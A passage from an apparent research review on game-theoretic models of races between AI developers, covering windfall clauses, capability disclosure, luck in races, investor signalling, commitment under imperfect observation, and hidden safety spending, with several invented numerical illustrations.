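Bova and colleagues study a more specific method, a "windfall clause", in which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner keeps less and the losers also place some value on the donations. As an invented example, suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 1, and both firms pledge half the prize to causes, valuing donated money half as much as money they keep. The front-runner's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Even after the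 donation, its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to about 0.34, while the laggard's rises from 0 to about 0.11.

Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw from such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities. The agreement would still depend on the winner paying, and the researchers warn that a firm with that much money might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

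Adding teams never reduces the risk under no information or public information, but it can under private information. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% under no information, from 42% to 67% under public information, and from 56% to 72% under private information. If μ is 5, the risk under private information falls from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Under public information with the same μ, it rises from 10% to 22%. The danger of a crowded industry, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found, may therefore depend partly on what the firms know about each other. However, the extra teams in the 2013 model bring their own resources. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up, since the new teams would probably remember each other's capabilities.

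### What luck changes

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker team can make the discovery first. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, although behind overall, had already discovered that graphite would work but failed to apply the finding.

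Their model has two states and keeps the earlier payoffs, but a state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)). Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. The 2013 model is the extreme case where m is infinite.

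The change matters most when the two sides are equally capable. In the 2013 model, equal rivals who know they are equal give up all precautions, since whoever is slightly less safe is certain to win. When luck also affects who wins, cutting safety by a tiny amount d raises a state's chance of winning by only md/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, but the cut lowers the state's payoff by d in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level s is 2/(em). With e at 1, that level is 0.2 if m is 10 and 0.4 if m is 5, and both states choose complete safety if m is 2 or less.

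Solving the model's equations for other gaps, again with e at 1 and both capabilities public, gives these disaster risks:

| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck (2013 model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 0% |

Luck makes close races much safer but uneven races somewhat more dangerous. For example, with a gap of 1 and m at 10, the laggard wins 11% of the time, and its safety level when it wins is only 0.11.

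Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because more recklessness probably wouldn't help the weaker state and the leader can be more careful. But when they learn they are close, they cut safety to gain a small edge. This second effect weakens quickly as the race becomes less decisive. When capabilities are private, a state never learns that its rival is out of reach or far behind, so weak states keep taking risks even when luck plays a larger part.

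Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the risks with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. Public information is less risky than private information when m is below 6, and riskier when m is above 6. As m approaches 0, the risk disappears in all three information cases. Having no information is never riskier than having private information, at any level of decisiveness. In both of these cases, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is already zero.

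The 2013 formulas make the original warning look even weaker at these settings. With no luck, they give a risk of 49.5% for both private and public information, and 20% for no information. When e is 0.9, a μ of 1.44 is almost exactly where private and public information tie, and public information is riskier only above it. A condition printed in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper would put the tie at 2.84, but that does not follow from the 2013 formulas. With other values of e and μ, the crossover could therefore occur at a level of decisiveness other than 6, or not at all.

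Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The loser may also run dangerous tests, for example, so they treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. The more the loser's precautions count, the higher the risk in all three information cases. This is because losers tend to be weaker and less careful, and because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, as with carbon emissions. When luck plays no part, nobody knows any capability, and e and μ are as above, the risk rises from 20% if only the winner's precautions count to 56% if both sides' count equally.

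Only the assumption about luck reverses the 2013 warning. The crossover at 6 comes from the version of the model where danger still comes only from the winner. Sharing responsibility for safety makes races riskier, but Emery-Xu and colleagues did not need that assumption to show that disclosure can help.

### How decisive is AI development?

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. They expect races to be less decisive early in research or in a new field, and more decisive near the end or when a technology improves on an existing one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, applies this to AI. If training known algorithms with more computing power is enough to produce transformative AI, small differences between the leading teams could be decisive, and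 it would be safer for them to hide their performance. If many approaches might work and nobody knows which, disclosure would be safer.

Their forum summary offers some evidence for the more hopeful view. Leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results while investing heavily in safety research, which the 2013 model would not predict for close rivals. This only weakly supports low decisiveness, because the laboratories could also have behaved this way if they minded losing to each other less than the model assumes, or thought the end of the race was many years away.

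The prospect is worse if scaling has made progress predictable. The leading American companies, which Amodei estimates are often only a few months apart, would then be close rivals in a decisive race, and openness between such rivals is dangerous in both models. A developer's beliefs about how decisive the race is also matter, because it chooses its precautions before it knows who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore raise the risk.

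Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for the model's effects in history. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. They argue that the United States rushed to build missiles because it wrongly thought it was behind, and that credible information might have prevented the race. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States kept building after learning that it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so this case supports only half of the argument.

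The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in the same month illustrates the danger of learning that a rival is close. The United States had given low priority to the speed of its satellite programme, but it launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the United States went on to increase its spending enormously. But the United States had also entered the Second World War by then, so its enmity towards Germany had grown along with its certainty. These cases make both effects believable, but they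 were chosen as illustrations and can't show how often each effect prevails.

### Fixed capabilities and simultaneous moves

Both models treat capability as fixed, and teams choose only how much of it to give up for safety. In practice, a laggard that learns it is behind can raise more money, copy the front-runner's methods or recruit its staff, so disclosure may change the gap as well as reveal it. A laggard may also not become more careful when it learns it is behind. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a 2021 version of this work found that a wider gap makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised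 AI Race Experiment* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that people who know they are losing become more careful.

Both models also have the teams choose their safety levels simultaneously. If one team could visibly commit first, the results could be very different. In the 2013 model, the risk was 40% with a gap of 0.3 and e at 0.5. If the laggard first commits to a safety level slightly above 0.7, the front-runner, knowing it is 0.3 ahead, can choose complete safety and still win. The risk drops to zero, the front-runner's payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, and the laggard's rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

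In this case, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer, because the front-runner sees that it can take full precautions without losing. As before, the laggard's commitment has to be irreversible, because once the front-runner has chosen complete safety, the laggard would gain by dropping to just below 0.7 and winning. The laggard also has to commit first, since a front-runner that commits first still chooses a safety level of 0.6. When e is 1, the laggard gets nothing from losing, however safe the winner is, so it has no reason to hold back.

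Work on ordinary contests for a prize also shows that the type of information matters. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) shows that in contests between individuals, disclosing how many players have entered and how much each values winning always lowers their expected total investment. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), by contrast, shows that letting players see each other's efforts strictly raises total effort. Under a standard contest formula, five players moving one after another put in more total effort than 24 players moving simultaneously. Openness policies could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether they reveal how strong developers are or how hard they are trying.

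Finally, both models fix in advance what each team knows, so no team decides whether to disclose its capability, lies about it or learns anything new during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure and espionage as subjects for later work. Economists in the 1980s modelled races in which firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that research in those models did not create a shared risk of disaster.

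Treating information as fixed also leaves out its effect on agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether self-interested countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, cites earlier work in which more uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium stable in more situations. Armstrong and colleagues, despite their warning about information, raise the opposite concern that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

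## Whether to publicise a training run or a capability result

A developer with a new result can publish it or keep quiet, and outsiders can draw conclusions either way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if sellers can prove at no cost how good their products are, buyers treat silence as bad news, and every seller except the worst discloses. AI developers don't publish everything they know, so at least one premise of this argument must fail for them.

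### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If it says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If it says nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

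Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that is equally likely to be strong, middling or weak. Investors would value the laboratory at $70 billion if they knew the model was strong, $30 billion if they knew it was middling and $20 billion if they knew it was weak. If no laboratory disclosed anything, they would value each at the average, $40 billion. A laboratory with a strong model therefore publishes its result. That lowers the average for silent laboratories to $25 billion, so a laboratory with a middling model publishes too. Investors then know that any laboratory still silent has a weak model, and they value that laboratory at $20 billion. Economists call this process unravelling.

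Unravelling happens only if the laboratory knows its own result, investors know that it knows, and it can prove the result at no cost. Investors must also think about why a laboratory would keep quiet. Milgrom notes that there is otherwise another Nash equilibrium, in which buyers ignore everything a salesman reports and he reports nothing useful. He excludes it because a buyer who received precise, relevant evidence would have no reason to ignore it. Finally, every laboratory must want to look as strong as possible. This is reasonable to assume when the audience is investors, but a developer may prefer its rivals to think it is weak.

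Milgrom also considers a salesman who has more data than the buyer can take in. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports only the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. If a laboratory ran 20 comparable benchmarks and published its five best scores, readers should assume that the other 15 were no higher than the lowest of the five. But they can only make this inference if they know that the laboratory ran 20. Milgrom suggested studying salesmen who have an unknown amount of data, but did not pursue the idea.

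### What lets a developer keep quiet

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's lecture notes for a Stanford course, describes two standard explanations for why firms stay silent. In Verrecchia (1983), disclosure has a cost, such as the harm to a firm when competitors learn its secrets. In Dye (1985), a firm may have no result to disclose and be unable to prove that it has none.

The table applies both to the invented laboratory. In the last two rows, disclosure is free, but the laboratory may not have finished testing its model. Investors would value a laboratory with no result at the average, $40 billion.

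| Situation | Who discloses | Value of a silent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs nothing | Strong and middling | $20 billion |
| Disclosure costs $15 billion | Strong only | $25 billion |
| Disclosure costs $50 billion | Nobody | $40 billion |
| 10% chance of having no result | Strong and middling | $25 billion |
| 50% chance of having no result | Strong only | $34 billion |

When disclosure costs $15 billion, a middling laboratory stays silent because it would be worth $15 billion after publishing and is worth $25 billion if it doesn't publish. A strong laboratory still gains by publishing, because it keeps $55 billion after the cost. When there is an even chance that a laboratory has no result, investors can't distinguish a weak laboratory that stays silent from one that is still testing, so the weak laboratory is worth $14 billion more than if they knew its result.

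The same logic helps explain when developers announce results. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's finding that a firm needs better news before it will disclose when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests that firms may delay disclosure because this cost falls over time. If the cost to the invented laboratory dropped from $15 billion to $4 billion, a middling laboratory would publish too. Once rivals can buy access to a model, its developer has less to lose by describing it, which may be why many details appear only at release.

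Publicising a training run also reduces doubt about whether a result exists. Rivals can't tell whether a secret run has finished, so they learn little from a developer's silence. Open Athena, by contrast, announced the date its Marin run would finish pretraining and forecast the model's score. If it publishes no score after that date, readers will have good reason to suspect that the score was disappointing.

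Disclosure costs also give developers a reason to decide on a policy before they know their results. If disclosure costs $15 billion, the hypothetical laboratory is worth an average of $35 billion across the three possible results, compared with $40 billion if it had promised never to disclose. It can't easily keep such a promise, because a strong result would tempt it to disclose. Smith notes that this loss to the firm isn't necessarily a loss to society, since competitors may benefit from what they learn.

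Firms also sometimes disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. These motives could also lead AI developers to publish embarrassing test results.

### Discouraging a laggard or spurring it on

Investors almost always welcome a strong result, but rivals may respond by producing either less or more. Smith says perhaps the most important question is whether good news for a firm is also good news for its competitors. News that a firm has cut its costs or made technical progress tends to make competitors produce less. Disclosing it both pleases investors and discourages competitors, so the firm has every reason to do so. News of strong demand for a product they all sell encourages competitors to produce more, so the firm has a reason to hide it.

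A capability result can both discourage and encourage rivals that are behind. If a developer shows that its model can do a month of research unaided, they may be discouraged to learn that the developer is ahead but encouraged to learn that current methods can achieve this.

Suppose a laggard is deciding whether to pay 20 for a training run that uses a new approach. It thinks the approach works with probability p. If the approach works, the laggard has a chance q of winning a prize worth 100, so the run's expected return is 100pq − 20. If the front-runner then reveals that the approach has worked, p rises to 1, but q falls to q′ because the front-runner has already started. The news makes the run more attractive to the laggard if q′ is greater than pq, and less attractive if q′ is smaller.

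In this table, q is 0.5 before the news.

| | Laggard had doubts (p = 0.3) | Laggard expected success (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −5: stays out | 25: starts a run |
| After, if the lead is small (q′ = 0.35) | 15: starts a run | 15: starts a run |
| After, if the lead is large (q′ = 0.15) | −5: stays out | −5: stays out |

Publicising a result makes the follower try harder if the result is surprising and the leader is only slightly ahead. It discourages the follower if everyone expected the approach to work and the leader is far ahead. In the other two cases, publicity doesn't change what the follower does.

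Deterrence is harder if the loser of the race also gets a payoff. Suppose the loser gets 30 whenever the approach works. A laggard that knows the approach works then expects 20.5 from a run, even against a large lead, so it will start one whatever it believed before. AI companies can earn money from the second-best model, so publicising a result probably isn't a dependable way to make an established competitor give up. It may be more effective against a company that has not yet raised the money to compete.

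Smith describes a related model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in which one firm may enter an established firm's market. If the entrant is optimistic or entry is cheap, the entrant will probably enter whatever it learns, so the established firm discloses everything to satisfy investors. If the entrant is pessimistic or entry is expensive, its decision may depend on the disclosure, so the established firm may keep some or all of its information secret. By this logic, a developer loses little by announcing a result if its main rivals are already racing as fast as they can, but it has more to lose if the news might persuade a hesitant government to fund a national project.

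A developer may also reveal only middling news. In Wagenhofer's (1990) model, which Smith also summarises, another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results, so silence may mean the result was either very bad or very good. An AI developer might behave this way if an exceptional result could lead a government to take control of the company.

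These examples concern whether a laggard competes, not how careful it is if it does. A rival that stays in the race after learning that it is close behind may also take fewer precautions, as in the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al.

### Revealing that something works, and revealing how

A developer can publicise an achievement while keeping its methods secret. The American atomic bomb project kept both secret during the Second World War. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed every government that such a weapon was possible, but not how to build one.

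News of an achievement can by itself redirect a rival's work. Suppose a laggard has four possible approaches, knows that exactly one works and needs a month to test each. On average, it finds the right one after 2.5 months. If an announcement reveals which approach succeeded, the laggard needs only one month. Even an apparently harmless detail, such as how many processors a developer used for a successful run, can help rivals judge whether larger runs are still worth paying for.

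Publishing the method helps a laggard more than publishing the result. In the earlier example, a laggard with a 15% chance of winning and a cost of 20 stayed out. If the front-runner's paper raises that chance to 35% and halves the cost, the laggard expects a return of 25 and starts a run. A front-runner that wants to deter rivals should therefore publicise its results without revealing its methods.

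Bostrom (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* when he asks which kinds of openness would benefit the world. He argues that publishing science and source code makes a race closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. It also helps small teams, because large groups have a disproportionate advantage when a team must make every discovery itself, but a small team may need to add only the last discovery when the others are public.

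Bostrom mainly worries that the front-runner in a close race can't pause without losing its lead. Suppose that making an AI system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished. A developer less than six months ahead would be overtaken while doing that work. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. With many developers close behind, at least one may be willing to continue without adequate safeguards.

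The 2013 race model gives a similar result. If losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, a front-runner that cuts its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 by publishing its methods raises the disaster risk from 70% to 90%. In this version of the model, rivals already know each other's capabilities, so the added risk comes entirely from the smaller lead.

Bostrom considers openness about capabilities more mixed. It may intensify a race, but it also helps governments and the public prepare, and forecasts of future risks could attract more money for safety research. It could also help a government take over a leading project, because officials would know when to step in. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers may find it easier to fool themselves about how safe a system is than about what it can do, so outside researchers could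 be especially useful in checking its safety.

He also suggests that openness may do less harm early on. Ideas published many years before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer might publish freely now and become secretive later. But openness that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. If developers could make that promise binding, rivals would have less reason to fear losing and could cooperate more easily.

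Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he offers no estimate of how much openness would narrow a race. His argument about pausing is more convincing for methods that rivals can copy quickly than for ones that require years of experience or enormous computing power.

### Investors, recruits and customers

Developers also publish for reasons that have little to do with influencing rivals. Bostrom mentions prestige and the chance to compare internal research with outside standards. He also notes that many researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because a researcher's publications show their skills to future employers. This matters most to talented young researchers, whom laboratories especially want to hire.

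These audiences want different information. An investor may need only a benchmark score, and a customer only evidence that the product works. A researcher wants to publish methods, which help competitors most. A developer that struggles to hire may therefore reveal more that is useful to competitors than one that struggles to raise money. A developer can also show some results to investors in confidence, but those results then can't deter rivals.

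Publishing a method can also increase demand for something else the company sells. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away its programs to sell consulting. By the same reasoning, a company that rents out computing power might gain from publishing a method that requires a lot of it.

### Which disclosures commit a developer

A training run that is already well under way can be a commitment, but a plan to start one usually isn't. Suppose a run costs 20, and the finished model is worth 30 to a developer with no competitor and 12 to each of two competing developers. A developer that has only announced a plan has spent nothing. If a rival visibly gets well into its own run first, the developer would lose 8 by going ahead, so it drops the plan.

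If the developer has already spent 15, it will finish even if a rival competes, because finishing costs only 5 more and still earns 12. A rival that knows this stays out to avoid losing 8. But the developer must publicise the run to get this benefit. A rival that doesn't know about the run may start its own, in which case each loses 8 overall. The developer must also be unable to recover the money. If it has only bought processors that it could use for other work, it hasn't committed itself to this run.

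Publishing a benchmark score doesn't by itself give a developer the first move. The developer can't undo the result, but it can still choose how fast to go next and how much to spend on safety.

A boast is cheap talk if listeners can't check it and every developer would gain by making it. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't verify this, partly because nobody has defined "best". A developer's claim to have the world's most capable model has the same weakness. A specific score that outsiders can reproduce, or a forecast they can check later, is much more informative.

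An unverifiable boast can still be informative if only a strong developer would gain from it. Suppose a believed boast raises a developer's value by 10 but provokes rivals to spend more. The rivals' spending lowers the value of a strong developer, which has a long lead, by 5 and that of a weak developer by 15. Only the strong developer gains by boasting, so listeners can believe the boast without proof. If investors respond to the boast but rivals ignore it, weak developers will boast too, and boasts will stop being informative.

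### When publicity decides who moves first

Publicity can turn a simultaneous game into a leader-follower game if the developer has already made an irreversible choice. In the invented safety race between two laboratories, if the first to fix its speed hides that speed from the second, the outcome is the same as if both had chosen simultaneously. If it instead chooses a slower speed and proves it to the second, its payoff is about 1% higher.

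The first laboratory therefore prefers to publicise its choice, as long as that gain exceeds any loss from disclosure. The second laboratory can also learn from silence. If disclosure causes no loss and a slow laboratory would have proved that it was slow, the second should assume that a silent laboratory is going faster. This is unravelling again, applied to a laboratory's actions instead of its model's quality.

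In the quantity game, proving that it is producing a lot raises the first firm's profit from 16 to 18, or 12.5%, so the firm would pay up to 2 to publicise its choice. In these examples, a developer has a much stronger reason to announce a huge purchase of computing power than a slowdown, although the slowdown helps both laboratories and reduces the risk of disaster. In either game, the proof has to be very clear, because Bagwell found that even slight noise can remove the first mover's advantage.

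A front-runner might also deter a laggard by being safer. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student's draft, models a front-runner that chooses how much to invest in capabilities and safety before a laggard decides whether to compete. To win, the laggard must outspend the front-runner on computing, and computing also costs the laggard more. If it gives up, it gets part of the benefit of the front-runner's AI, unless the AI causes a catastrophe.

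The front-runner can make the laggard give up by spending more on capabilities, which makes competing more expensive, or more on safety, which makes losing less frightening. If it spends less on capabilities, it must spend more on safety to keep the laggard out. In Currie's equilibrium, the front-runner usually spends just enough on both to make the laggard indifferent between competing and giving up. Both amounts can be higher than would be best for society.

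Currie assumes the order of moves, so his model doesn't explain how disclosure might create that order. He also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the risks and that the laggard sees exactly what the front-runner spends on each. The second way of deterring a laggard depends on that last assumption, because safety spending that the laggard can't see won't make it more willing to lose.

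## Safety spending that rivals cannot see, and what tests can prove

A laboratory that slows down to get its rival to slow down has to let the rival see its speed. In the invented safety race, a first mover that had slowed to 0.281 would gain by returning to 0.330 once its rival had settled on 0.319. A laboratory that only promises 0.281 can choose 0.330 in private.

The rival can work this out too. If it expects the promiser to go at 0.330, it speeds up slightly to 0.332, which gives the promiser a reason to speed up again. The only speeds that neither laboratory wants to change are one third each, the same as without the promise.

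Both laboratories do better when one believes the other's lie than when it trusts nothing. The deceived laboratory gets 0.335, a little more than the 0.333 it gets without trust, because the liar's speed is still slightly below one third. The liar gains only about 0.004 by breaking its word, so a modest penalty would keep it honest if every breach were detected. If only one breach in ten were detected, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

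### When the rival's view is slightly blurred

Between seeing a choice perfectly and not seeing it at all lies the case that Bagwell studied in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, where the second mover gets a report of the first mover's choice that is occasionally wrong. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested his result with a small game. The participants saw only the labels "left" and "right", but the payoffs came from a market in which the first mover can be aggressive or normal and the second can yield or compete. In German marks, with the first mover's payoff first, they were:

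| First mover's choice | Second mover yields | Second mover competes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Normal | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The second mover wants to yield to an aggressive first mover and compete with a normal one. If the second mover sees the first mover's choice perfectly, the first mover chooses to be aggressive and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose that one report in a hundred is wrong, and that the second mover is certain the first mover has been aggressive. The second mover will then treat any report of "normal" as an error and yield anyway. But if the second mover yields whatever the report, the first mover does better by playing normal and collecting 6.40, so the second mover's certainty would be wrong. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises (a pure-strategy equilibrium) is the one from the simultaneous game, where the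 first mover plays normal and the second competes.

The same thing happens in the safety race. A rival that is certain its competitor chose 0.281 will dismiss an inspector's report of 0.330 as a misreading, so the competitor can choose 0.330 without changing the rival's behavior. This holds only if every report is possible after every choice. If the inspector could misread a speed by at most 0.01, a report of 0.330 would prove that the competitor had broken its promise. An inspection that is always roughly right can therefore support a commitment better than one that is usually exact but sometimes far off.

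Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. With 1% noise, Huck and Müller's game has an equilibrium in which the first mover is aggressive 99% of the time. A report of "normal" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, and the second mover responds to it by yielding 49% of the time. The first mover earns 4.78 on average, almost the full 4.80, and still earns 4.60 with 10% noise. Another mixed equilibrium lies close to the outcome of simultaneous play, so van Damme and Hurkens also needed a theory of equilibrium selection. Under their theory, players select the equilibrium that is better for the first mover.

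This equilibrium holds because the first mover occasionally chooses the other action, which gives the second mover a reason to take an unwelcome report seriously. In AI, a rival will act on a report of cheating only if it already thinks cheating is possible.

Huck and Müller ran the game with 120 economics students, 40 at each of three noise levels, for five rounds with a new partner each time. The number of first movers, out of 20, who chose the aggressive option was:

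| Chance of a wrong report | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction looked reasonable when the noise was obvious and players were inexperienced, but it failed as they learned. In a further session with 10% noise and ten rounds, 9 of 11 first movers ended up choosing aggressive. Second movers mostly took the report at face value, competing after only 16 of 212 reports of "aggressive". First movers discovered this and took advantage of it. The students had only two options each, and Huck and Müller expect that with more options, play might settle somewhere between the two outcomes.

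A cost of observing can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a small amount to observe the first mover's action, both players get the payoffs they would get if the action were invisible. A second mover who is sure what it will see has no reason to pay, so the first mover can change its action unobserved. The result disappears if players sometimes make mistakes, because observing then has value. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that contests in which the second mover can pay for more precise observation have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. For games with many players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that slight noise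 leaves at least one of the original outcomes nearly unchanged, barring special coincidences in the payoffs.

Slight noise is therefore a weaker threat to commitment than Bagwell's abstract suggests. But in all this work, the first mover can't choose the report that the other players get. A developer's rivals often get no report of its safety spending, or only what the developer decided to publish.

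### Visible computing power and hidden safety work

Developers find it hard to hide a data centre or a large order for processors, but much easier to conceal how they divide that computing power between capability research and safety.

If a laboratory divides its computing power only between research and safety, a rival that knows the total and sees the amount used for research can work out the amount used for safety. A laboratory with 100 units that visibly uses 70 for research must be using 30 for safety. If the rival knows only that the total is either 80 or 110 units, the same 70 could leave 10 or 40 for safety, and a laboratory that wants to look careful will claim to have 110. The invented race avoids this problem by assuming that a laboratory's safety is always 1 minus its speed.

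Real developers also need computing power to serve customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that split their computing between research, safety and customers. Even a rival that knows a laboratory's total computing power and the share used for research can work out only what safety and customers receive together. A competitor would struggle, for example, to confirm OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for monitoring from the size of the company's data centres.

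A rival can still estimate a hidden choice by working out what would be in the other laboratory's interest. Suppose two laboratories in the safety race start equal, and one visibly doubles its computing power while keeping its safety share secret. It now makes twice the progress for any given split. This is the same as the earlier race with a front-runner whose speed counts double, so each laboratory can predict the other's choice without seeing it. The bigger laboratory raises its safety level from 67% to about 72%, because it can give up some speed and still compete, and the smaller one cuts its own from 67% to about 62%. These predictions depend on how well each laboratory understands what the other wants. A rival that underestimates how much a competitor fears disaster will also underestimate how much that competitor spends on preventing one.

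Visible computing power can also make a promise of restraint believable without anyone seeing the safety work. In the first example, the laboratory that promised a speed of 0.281 was tempted only to go faster. If it visibly lacked the computing power to do so, it would go at 0.281, the rival would respond with 0.319, and both would get the full benefit of the commitment. A ceiling of 0.300 would give the first laboratory a payoff of 0.336, slightly less than full commitment would, and a ceiling above one third would change nothing. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to a range of actions. They prove that if the available ranges divide the possible actions into successive intervals, the leader earns at least as much as without commitment and at most as much as with full commitment.

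A ceiling of this kind is reliable only to the extent that computing power determines speed. A laboratory can rent more processors, or find a better algorithm that runs faster on the ones it has. The ceiling also does not measure how well the laboratory uses what it sets aside for safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a reason to expect limited benefits from making safety work visible. Its example is the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that American developers signed at the White House in 2026. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop. Audits may get each laboratory to put more effort into safety, but they don't change what it gains from going faster. In the paper's model, each of N laboratories counts only one Nth of the danger its research creates, so all of them race.

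That argument is convincing for safety work that doesn't slow a laboratory down. It is weaker where safety and speed compete for the same resources, because a rival that sees more safety work can also tell that the laboratory is moving more slowly, and in the invented race the rival slows down in response. Because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* holds safety effort fixed, it can't capture that response. It does find that if all research is open, laboratories slow to the pace they would jointly choose, because each discovery then moves every laboratory forward and none gains a private lead. Bostrom's worry that openness makes races closer suggests the opposite. The difference depends on whether laboratories still have something to race for once a discovery is shared, and the paper acknowledges that real releases come late and leave out research that laboratories keep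 private.

### Effort moves towards what outsiders can measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when someone has several tasks and others can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. In their standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and careful thinking. An employer who cares about those as well as test scores may do better to pay a flat salary.

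Outsiders can measure an AI system's capabilities more easily than its safety, which pulls a developer's effort towards capabilities. The same problem arises within safety work, where test results are easier to measure than, say, how carefully an engineer attends to warning signs in an internal system.

In an invented example, a laboratory divides 100 units of safety effort between work that outsiders can measure, m, and work they can't, h. The safety it achieves is √m + √h, so each extra unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before. Without publicity, the laboratory splits its effort 50–50 and achieves 14.1. If publicity doubles the reward for measured safety, the laboratory maximises 2√m + √h instead and moves to an 80–20 split. Its published results improve, but its actual safety falls to 13.4.

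Publicity can still be worthwhile if it makes the laboratory work harder overall. At the same 80–20 split, total effort would have to rise by about 11% to restore the original level of safety. Outsiders who see only the measured part can't tell whether total effort has risen that much.

### Being found out

In the models so far, rivals either can or cannot see how safely a laboratory works. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which others discover unsafe work with some probability. Two teams need W rounds of development to win a large prize, B. In each round they also share a smaller benefit, b, from selling products. A safe team pays a cost, c, each round. An unsafe team avoids this cost and works k times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. If others discover its unsafe work in a given round, customers refuse its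 products and it loses that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues assume that teams copy others that are doing better, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and work out which behaviour spreads. Safe behaviour tends to prevail if a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival would do better by being safe.

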